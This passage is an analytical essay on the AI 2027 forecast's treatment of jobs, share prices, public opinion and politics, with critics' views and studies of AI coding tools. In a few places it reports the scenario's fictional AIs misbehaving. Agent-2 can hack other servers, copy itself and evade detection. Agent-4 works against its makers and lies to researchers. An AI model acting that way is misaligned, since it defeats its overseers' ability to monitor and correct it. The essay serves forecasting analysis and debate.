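# Jobs, Markets and Public Opinion in the AI 2027 Scenario Before Superintelligence

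## What the scenario says about jobs, markets and the public

AI 2027 is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project, an American AI forecasting nonprofit, released it on 3 April 2025. In the story, a leading American company uses its AI systems to develop better ones, which then do AI research even faster. The company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027 in one ending and in April 2028 in the other. Most of the text is about laboratories, spies and governments. AI 2027 says less about jobs, share prices and public opinion, and several of its most exact figures on them are in footnotes.

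### The authors and their method

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again, and they did this many times. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. According to the AI Futures Project's web edition, the team also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold.

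In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), from a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team wanted the most plausible story it could write at the scenario's level of detail, and accepted that most particular details would be wrong. On a few large matters (when powerful AI arrives, whether its goals match those its makers intended, how far the government gets involved), the team wrote down roughly what it thought most likely. It had to fill in the rest. The social figures are mostly among the details it filled in, so an approval rating of −35% is better read as a guess at the approximate range than as a point forecast.

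Lifland also described how this kind of writing can leave out startling events. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome for the month will never include it, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland now thinks the correction probably did not go far enough. The story's economy and politics support his view. AI 2027 has no market crash or recession before October 2027, and it never mentions the congressional elections of November 2026.

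The scenario's title has caused some confusion. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Their median estimates were somewhat later.

### OpenBrain, its models and the research speed-up

AI 2027 centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain releases a model named Agent-1 in early 2026 and a version ten times cheaper, Agent-1-mini, late that year. It keeps Agent-2 (January 2027) and Agent-3 (March 2027) inside the company. Agent-3 can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, faster and more cheaply. In July 2027 OpenBrain sells the public a model close to Agent-3, called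 Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. By September the company has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, but the public does not hear of it until October.

The plot is driven by faster AI research, which AI 2027 measures with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". The multiplier is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

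Those numbers cover only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, and AI help leaves the growth of computing power roughly unchanged. A speed-up of *m* on algorithms therefore gives an overall speed-up of something like (*m* + 1)/2, or 5.5 when *m* is 10 (AI 2027 gives about 5). The speed-up is also relative to the pace of human researchers, so it doesn't remove diminishing returns. If human researchers would have hit them after ten years, researchers working a hundred times faster would hit them after about five weeks.

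The speed-up happens inside OpenBrain, on models that nobody can buy, and this shapes the social side of the story. In May 2027 the President's advisers wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, and OpenBrain's decision to hold back Agent-2 and Agent-3 gives them "some breathing room before any job loss". The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on computing power, shows a similar pattern. The leading company uses 28% of its computing power to serve customers in 2026 and only 18% in the third quarter of 2027. Its total computing power triples over the same period, so customers still get nearly twice as much as before. Sales boom, while the public judges AI by models that are some way behind the best.

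### The claims in date order

The table lists the story's social and economic claims by the date at which they appear.

| Date in the story | Claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI companies' revenues tripled over 2025; OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion; annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion | Footnote |
| Late 2026 | The stock market is up 30% in 2026 | Main text |
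| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil"; people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn very high pay | Main text |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, DC | Main text |
| 2026, whole year | OpenBrain's revenue is $35 billion | Box on the website |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain pays about $4 billion a year for people to record themselves doing long tasks | Main text and footnote |
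| July 2027 | Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped; consultants who integrate AI into businesses have never done better | Main text |
| July 2027 | 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove, 15% are unsure: net approval −35% | Main text |
| July 2027 | 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI "a close friend" | Main text |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's net rating is falling towards −40% | Footnote |
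| August 2027 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to a historic stock-market boom | Main text |
| October 2027 | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | Main text |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024 | Footnote |
| October 2027 | Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in twelve months | Footnote |

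AI 2027 describes a split within one profession in the labour market of late 2026. AI can now do everything that a computer science degree teaches, which hurts people whose main asset is the degree, while people who can direct a team of AIs and catch its mistakes become scarce and expensive. AI has taken some jobs and created others, but the scenario gives no figures for either in 2026. A month later, OpenBrain is paying people to record themselves solving long problems so that it can train Agent-2. A footnote calculates the cost as $4 billion, based on about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year.

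OpenBrain, the chip designer Nvidia, and the companies that have made best use of AI assistants lead the 30% rise in share prices. AI 2027 doesn't name a stock index or mention OpenBrain listing its shares, but OpenBrain's place among the leaders suggests that they trade publicly by then.

The AI Futures Project has published different figures for OpenBrain's 2026 revenue. The table uses the website's $35 billion, but the group's computing supplement gives the leading company $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also from the group, gives a third figure, $55 billion of *annualised* revenue by 2026, along with a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue for the year. The same post puts OpenBrain's annualised revenue at $18 billion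 at the end of 2025. If the $55 billion is the rate at the end of 2026, steady growth between the two points yields about $33 billion for the year, which is close to the website's figure and well below the supplement's. The website and the supplement both put OpenBrain's 2026 computing costs at $40 billion, which the supplement's revenue figure would cover but the website's would not.

In AI 2027, ordinary people first get real experience of the technology in July 2027. Agent-3-mini is useful for remote office work and leisure, new apps flood the market, and almost every white-collar profession has several credible start-ups promising to "disrupt" it. Investors put billions into firms that build products on top of other companies' models. The public regards AI as a plot by large technology companies to take its jobs. AI 2027 describes the whole conversation about AI as confused and chaotic,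 with enthusiasts celebrating and sceptics listing the things Agent-3-mini still cannot do.

In August, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular but carries on because it believes slowing down would mean losing to China. It offers voters job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the stock market as evidence that things are going well. AI 2027 gives neither a budget for these programmes nor the number of people they reach.

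In October, somebody inside OpenBrain leaks a memo to the *New York Times* with evidence that Agent-4 is working against the people who run it. The newspaper also reports that the model could automate most white-collar jobs. A "massive backlash" follows, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify it. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Some worry about jobs, some about dangerous capabilities, and some about AI with the wrong goals.

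In that month, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs, yet unemployment has risen by one percentage point and is well within its historic range. (The footnote has "1%", which only makes sense as a percentage point.) "AI 2027" does not define a remote-work job or give their number. Suppose they made up a fifth of all American jobs. A quarter of that is 5% of employment, five times the rise in unemployment. Most of the people who used to do that work must then have found other work, left the labour force, or stayed on the payroll while AI did the tasks. "AI 2027" mentions new jobs and adds that economists remain split on the effects, but does not otherwise explain the gap. The change is also fast, because Agent-3-mini has been on sale for about three months, though businesses had weaker models before it.

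The government responds to the leak by placing several officials alongside OpenBrain's managers on a joint Oversight Committee. The scenario then splits into two endings, with the committee voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears about the model. Until then the public has very little influence on what OpenBrain does, because officials put the race with China first. After the slowdown vote, Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, modelled on the COVID-19 pandemic cheques. Public opinion still turns further against AI, although OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to around −20% by March 2028.

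### Net approval, salience and the "most important problem"

Net approval is the percentage of people who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. For OpenBrain in July 2027 that is 25 − 60 = −35. This figure leaves out people who are unsure, so a company with 5% approval, 40% disapproval and 55% unsure would also score −35, even though most people hadn't made up their minds about it. Only 15% are unsure about OpenBrain, so most people already have a view. The August footnote switches from "approval" to "favorability", which pollsters usually treat as a separate question. Approval is whether people think someone is doing a good job, while favorability is whether they have a good opinion of them. AI 2027 seems to treat the two as one series. Both ratings are of OpenBrain, and a poll about AI in general could come out differently.

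Disliking a company may have no effect on how a person votes. Political scientists therefore separate the side people take on an issue from its salience, which is how important they think it is compared with other issues. The usual way to measure salience in the United States is a question that the polling firm Gallup has asked for decades about the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words and name dozens of different subjects, so an issue can rank first with a fairly small share. In a footnote to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI tops Gallup's poll for the first time, at 20%.

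In October, at the height of the backlash, 20% of the public name AI as the country's biggest problem. That share looks modest given that 60% already disapproved of OpenBrain in July. Even if everyone who names AI comes from that 60%, two thirds of the group name something else. The question also doesn't measure what people want done about AI. In the slowdown ending, some Americans want AI shut down and others want to race faster, and people in either camp could name it as the biggest problem.

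The AI Futures Project runs a yearly prediction survey with the group AI Digest that includes questions about public opinion. In the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reported that the typical participant had overestimated how much public attention AI would get in 2025, and that the project's own staff had predicted it comparatively well.

### What December 2026 can test

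Readers can check AI 2027's claims about 2026 now or within weeks. For the rise in share prices, they need only an index and the closing prices on the last trading day of the year. For the protest in Washington, they can check the location and the size of the crowd. Revenue and valuation require a real company to stand in for OpenBrain. The authors used OpenAI when they graded the scenario's first year, and found revenue slightly ahead of the forecast and valuation well behind. "Turmoil" among junior software engineers is harder to check because it could mean fewer vacancies, lower employment among recent graduates or falling pay. AI 2027 sets no threshold for any of these, so any verdict depends partly on which measure the judge picks.

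The scenario's predictions for 2027 can't be tested yet. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* sorts the scenario's predictions into six classes, including "Confirmed", "On Track", "Behind" and, for cases like these, "Not Yet Testable". Polls and hiring data from 2026 can still show which way public opinion and hiring are moving, and how far they would have to move to reach the scenario's numbers in time.

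The timing of the scenario's social claims depends on AI capabilities. Companies stop hiring programmers, for example, because models like Agent-3-mini exist. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures it could quantify. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90%. At that pace, counted from the scenario's publication, December 2026 would correspond to somewhere between June and October 2026 in the scenario, and the events of July 2027 would happen between October 2027 and mid-2028. A social claim that looks late in December 2026 may therefore be late only because the capabilities behind it are late. The length of the delay is disputed, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its update of 10 November 2026 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

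Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows". Up to that point they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the speed-up compounds, and they think progress from a capable AI engineer to AI better than humans at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says the group's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The approval ratings, the near-halt in programmer hiring, the 20% and the unemployment figure all come after April 2027.

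AI 2027 mostly extends technical trends. Its published supplements cover timelines, the pace of takeoff, computing power, AI goals and security, but not employment or public opinion. Revenue is the exception among the social figures. The AI Futures Project started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, let the growth rate slow gradually, and compared the result with a study by the forecasting firm FutureSearch of the companies that have grown fastest from $1 billion to $100 billion in sales. The scenario doesn't show how it reached its other social figures, such as the −35% or the one-point rise in unemployment, so readers can't check the reasoning behind them.

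## The authors' view: discontent that changes little until late

In AI 2027, Americans are unhappy about AI for about a year before this affects any decision at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain the delay in any one passage, but the story implies several reasons. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, which delays most of the job losses and leaves outsiders unaware of how fast AI is improving. The White House knows that AI is unpopular but is more afraid of losing to China. It offers voters some benefits and points to rising share prices. The research also moves too fast for Congress to pass a law about it.

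### Secrecy and the delay in job losses

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to focus on its own research. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. In a footnote about the previous year, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that researchers had warned about companies using AI internally to speed up AI research, but OpenBrain cites AI's ability to do this as a reason not to inform the public.

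Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), adds a commercial motive. He expects a company whose AI is rapidly improving itself to release few new models because it would rather use its resources to improve faster. Kokotajlo gave political reasons in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap, partly because they would fear a public backlash and being shut down. He cited the precedent of the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding.

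If Kokotajlo is right, public opinion affects OpenBrain well before October 2027, because the more anger its leaders expect its models to cause, the more reason they have to hide them.

OpenBrain can hold models back only while it has a comfortable lead. In July 2027 its American rivals release models close to the one it had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini. Closer rivals would force an earlier release, and job losses would also start earlier. Max Harms expects this in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He predicted that models at Agent-2's level would be on the market in May 2027. He argued that companies need releases to attract staff and investors, and that Google would release its models even if OpenAI held back.

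In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the race had turned out closer than they had realised, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years. A two-month lead would leave much less room for secrecy than the scenario requires, because OpenBrain has Agent-3 for four months before it sells the cheaper version.

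### What officials believe and what they fear

By May 2027 the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but most academics, politicians, civil servants and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is because very few people have access to the newest models and because the truth sounds like science fiction. They add in a footnote that the range of respectable opinion shifts just fast enough to stay a little ahead of what already exists, so people get used to each step but find the next one absurd. The language models of 2022 would have sounded like science fiction in 2012, and the agents of 2026 would have sounded like it in 2022.

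In Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the government catches on in early 2027, long before the public, which first hears of Agent-4 in October. Harms disagreed with much of the scenario's politics but thought the passage on underestimation would prove "spot on". He also doubted that selling a strong model cheaply would stop people from underestimating AI. In his exchange with the authors, he predicted that some people would try Agent-3-mini, dwell on its failures and assume that AI would never get much better. Others would use the most expensive models and conclude the opposite, and each group would think the other insane. A public this divided can be angry about AI without demanding anything in particular. This happens in the slowdown ending, where some people demand that the government save them and others blame it for the whole problem.

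Those who do understand the technology are mainly afraid of China. In February 2027, officials who see Agent-2 are most interested in its hacking skills, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. China then steals the model. Alexander expects hacking to be the first AI skill that frightens governments, because AI is improving especially quickly at coding and hacking doesn't require a laboratory. He thinks this fear will get governments involved but weaken the case for a pause, since no official will want to face China's automated hackers without an equivalent. In July, OpenBrain's rivals ask for rules to slow it down, but they fail because the company already has the President's support.

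Two real-world examples fit this premise. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In March 2026 the White House released a national AI framework that focused on overriding state rules, even though only 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, according to *The Coming AI Backlash* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. But AI wasn't yet doing a quarter of the country's remote jobs, so ignoring its unpopularity did the White House less political harm than it would in the story.

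Harms doesn't believe that AI would be the President's second priority, though he thinks it could be the Defense Department's. In his view, administrations follow the news, and their top priorities would be some crisis, a cultural dispute or household finances. One of the authors answered that the ranking does refer to the whole administration, and asked why AI would not be second once it matched the best human hackers. Harms was arguing that the government would give AI too little attention, but his point also implies that a White House preoccupied with household finances might react to job losses sooner than the one in AI 2027 does.

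The claim that benefits and rising share prices delay a public backlash has the least support. OpenBrain's net approval is still falling in August 2027, so the White House's job training and unemployment insurance don't make AI popular. These measures only need to stop public anger from interfering with the race, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why they would succeed. Kokotajlo has since described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. The August measures are best read as a forecast of a weak response that lasts only because share prices keep rising and little time is left.

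### Too little time for politics

Alexander draws the political conclusion most directly. He writes that at this speed there is no time for a grassroots safety campaign or even safety legislation, and that everything depends on the company's leaders, its alignment team (the researchers trying to give the AI the goals its makers intended) and ordinary employees who might revolt. He calls this "ten people on the inside", a phrase he took from a LessWrong post.

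The dates in the story support him. In the race ending, Congress has about two months between the leak in October 2027 and superintelligence. With research sped up 50 times, OpenBrain makes roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Two months of hearings would therefore cover some eight years of research at the human pace, if diminishing returns did not set in first. The next presidential election is in November 2028. The only law Congress passes before superintelligence in either ending sends payments to displaced workers. In 2025, Harms offered an even-odds bet that Congress would pass nothing serious about existential risks from AI within 30 months, a period that ends at about the time the story splits.

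Employees have more influence than voters. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after intense staff protests. The 10,000 people who marched in Washington a year earlier don't change any decision that the story mentions. But OpenBrain has fewer dissenters on its staff by then, because in May it used new security clearances to sideline or fire people who sympathised with AI safety, fearing that they would become whistleblowers.

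Alexander and Kokotajlo both want more people to be able to examine what AI companies are doing. Alexander suggests that companies publish safety cases, documents arguing that a system is safe to use, so that hundreds of people check their plans instead of tens. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project post, he wrote that he had changed his mind because rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and China will learn what is happening through its spies whether or not Americans do. He proposed that companies publish the abilities of their internal models once these pass set test scores, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers supervised access. He conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions, but said that a much wider range of people would take part in the debate.

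### The leak and the two 6–4 votes

The public matters at one point in the story, when the memo leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The memo had already circulated inside OpenBrain in September, when the safety team asked the company to stop using Agent-4. The leaders were interested but hesitated, because the evidence was circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, was only two months behind. The leak changes who makes the decision, though the evidence about Agent-4 stays the same. The White House, which was already nervous, sets up the Oversight Committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to fear that the AI is working against its makers, the power of a single private company, and ordinary concerns such as job losses. Concern about jobs therefore helps bring about the committee, but the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

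Kokotajlo's argument in the AI Futures Project post suggests that the leak could easily have failed. He argued that even leaders with the worst intentions would tell the President about their project early. A President who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could then help to discredit the leak. In AI 2027 the President has known about OpenBrain's models for months, yet the leak still leads to government oversight within weeks.

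The ten-member committee splits 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result. "Immense public pressure" helps to decide the vote for a slowdown in one ending. The same pressure fails in the other, although the two endings share everything that comes before the vote, including the leak, the subpoenas and the 20% of Americans who name AI as the most important problem. A backlash in this story can therefore make the vote close without determining the result.

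Despite the narrow margin, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the race ending was the most plausible continuation, and they wrote it first. They then looked for the most likely path from the same starting point to a future in which humans stay in control, which was harder to write. They say slowing down is the better choice, though they don't endorse everything that follows from it in the story. Their best guess in April 2025 was that public pressure would peak in October 2027 and fail.

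Because so few people vote on the committee, small accidents matter more than opinion polls. A clearer test result or a different appointment could change the outcome even if public opinion stayed the same, and a large shift in public opinion might not change any member's vote. The story leaves open how the officials and the executives vote, so readers can't tell whether the members closest to the electorate are the ones who give way.

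When the committee votes to slow down, people who wanted AI stopped gain only a safer design and a few slower months. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. When the researchers catch Agent-4 lying, OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By February 2028, a successor speeds it up 200 times.

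In the race ending, the public's preference has no effect. In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he sides with them. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no political consequences for him. By the end of December, the mood is "incredible optimism", with a fast-growing economy and friendlier politics. The massive backlash has lasted about two months.

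### Job losses before the "breathing room"

In AI 2027, the government has "breathing room before any job loss" in May 2027. Taken literally, this contradicts the scenario's account of turmoil among junior software engineers a few months earlier.

The phrase reflects the thinking of the President's advisers, who may mean mass unemployment and not count the troubles of one profession. If so, the contradiction is mostly loose wording, but the argument about secrecy is still weaker, because withholding Agent-2 and Agent-3 can only delay the job losses those two models would cause. Agent-1-mini is already on sale and is easy to adapt to different kinds of work. Companies would keep finding uses for it through the first half of 2027, and OpenBrain's rivals have their own products. Job losses should therefore grow during those months, even without a new release from OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues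 don't describe the labour market between January and July.

The protest in Washington also comes before the withheld models exist. Many people in late 2026 fear that the *next* wave of AI will take their jobs, and that fear can lead them to protest even if they are still employed. Withholding the models can limit how many people AI puts out of work in early 2027, but it does much less to limit how many are worried.

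### Criticisms of the social picture

Harms found it hard to believe that OpenBrain would be so unpopular. He expected AI companies and their models to be better at public relations, and thought the leading company would have a positive rating by 2028. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI 2027* replied that the public mood was already hostile and that the scenario only extends that trend. The polling CFR reports is so far more consistent with the commenter's view, although it covers AI in general rather than any one company.

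Harms also doubted the force of the leak. He imagined serious people calling the *New York Times* report exaggerated, OpenBrain's press office disputing it, and other news about the President crowding it out. If 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem, he wrote, the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. That reads too much into the number, since 20% is enough to top Gallup's list. His doubts about the committee are harder to answer. He thought political leaders would respond to warnings about an AI's goals by asking for better oversight, as they would with human subordinates, rather than a fundamentally different kind of system. The authors attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, so if Harms is right, the vote would have to depend more on public pressure. He considers the race ending the only realistic one.

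A LessWrong reader objected to the claim that 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend in July 2027. The reader thought 10% was a lot for such a rapid cultural shift, since Agent-3-mini has been out for less than a month by then. A reply, apparently from one of the authors, accepted the point. The figure could still hold if most of these friendships began with earlier chatbots.

One critic made the more damaging argument that replacing most white-collar work would end the world as people know it, and that the authors had hardly thought through the consequences. Another reader defended them, saying that the four months between the release of Agent-3-mini and November 2027 are too short for widespread disorder. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI 2027* gave further reasons why society would change slowly while AI research sped up: AI is better at some tasks than at others, companies keep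 their best models for internal use, computing power is scarce, and people and businesses take time to adopt even what they can buy.

These replies explain why there are no riots, but they make another part of the story harder to believe. If adoption is slow, AI is unlikely to be doing a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October. One of the authors wrote in the same discussion that Agent-3-mini would probably be no better than the median employee at remote jobs outside AI research. To reach that share, businesses would probably have had to start reorganising earlier, with weaker models. Job losses would then have been building since 2026, and the public would have had more than four months to react. The story therefore depends on companies adapting quickly while politics adapts slowly. That could happen, since a manager can buy a subscription without waiting for a majority in Congress, but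 Kokotajlo and colleagues do not make this argument.

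## Two rival forecasts for the economy: slow change and sudden shock

AI 2027 assumes that businesses can hand work over to AI very quickly without much harm to the economy. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point and the stock market has boomed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI, so they expect it to take over work much more slowly. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, imagined a scenario in which businesses replace office workers quickly and the economy collapses because those workers stop spending.

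The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually over several decades. It contrasts them with "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour over about the next decade. Change in the AI 2027 scenario is faster than either group expects, with AI doing a quarter of remote work within three years.

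### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, about two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a better model affects the economy only once somebody builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work. They call developing new methods "invention" and developing products "innovation". Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads.

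Products take time because a model that does well on a test can still be unreliable at work. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis in old records but comes too late to help a new patient.

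Developers find many such flaws only when people use the product. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years because the company has to test each stage on real roads.

Adoption is slower than counts of users suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, they report, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

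The last step, reorganising work, took decades with electricity. Steam-powered factories lined up their machines along a central power shaft. According to Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor didn't give owners the full benefit. They had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the factory to suit the flow of materials. Some changes also need agreement among many organisations or a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

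If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, OpenBrain's research speed-up matters much less for jobs than it seems to. A lab that improves its algorithms 50 times faster speeds up invention, but hospitals, courts and accounting departments still change at the same pace as before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would remove the obstacles to change, because most of these lie outside the AI. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

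The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because a firm could take on a model like Agent-3-mini without rebuilding its offices. Unlike an electric motor, which was a new kind of machine, the model could work much as a remote employee does, with the same email and documents as everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that someone still has to decide what the AI should do and take responsibility for the result. They also say that society can use laws and professional norms to keep people in that role. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, as they acknowledge, and a government that wanted faster automation could ignore it.

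Their position has moved since 2025. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as AI improving itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made measuring progress towards self-improvement one of their main research aims (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers.

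In the November essay, Kapoor and colleagues also treat the obstacles as things people can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who ignore the trials and people who note the delay but look no further, and they ask whether regulators could make testing faster. Faster trials would bring the benefits sooner, and similar reforms in other industries could also bring job losses sooner.

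Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the social half of AI 2027 is Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like". They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about social effects mostly did not even get the direction right, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast.

### Programmers as the test case

The slow view should fail first in software, because the models are very good at programming, programmers adopted them quickly, and few regulations stand in the way. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into three stages: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shrunk the second. The paper cites earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so much of the job would remain even if coding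 were instant.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code developers write with AI tools reaches users. The study combined public records from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's internal data on who uses which AI tools, and followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. It matched each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers at the same date were using AI privately, which would have made comparisons with them misleading.

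The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines of code as the developer typed, the second were agents that worked alongside the developer, and the third are agents that complete tasks alone. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 40% with the first generation, by 140% once developers added the second, and by 180% with all three. The number of projects that a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (finished versions that go out to users) rose by 30%.

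Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means badly. A simplified version with equal weights shows the effect. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, and *Y* the finished output, with all three starting at 1:

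*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Beyond the first doubling, better coding tools add little unless the human stage also speeds up.

The researchers then looked at four large marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. In AI 2027, new apps flood the market in July 2027, two years after this milder increase began. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the gain could be.

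A study of a single company suggests that the human stage gives way more easily than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

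The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise was a firm-wide trend, and the study's main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools, and rose further as they gained experience. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was about 12%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

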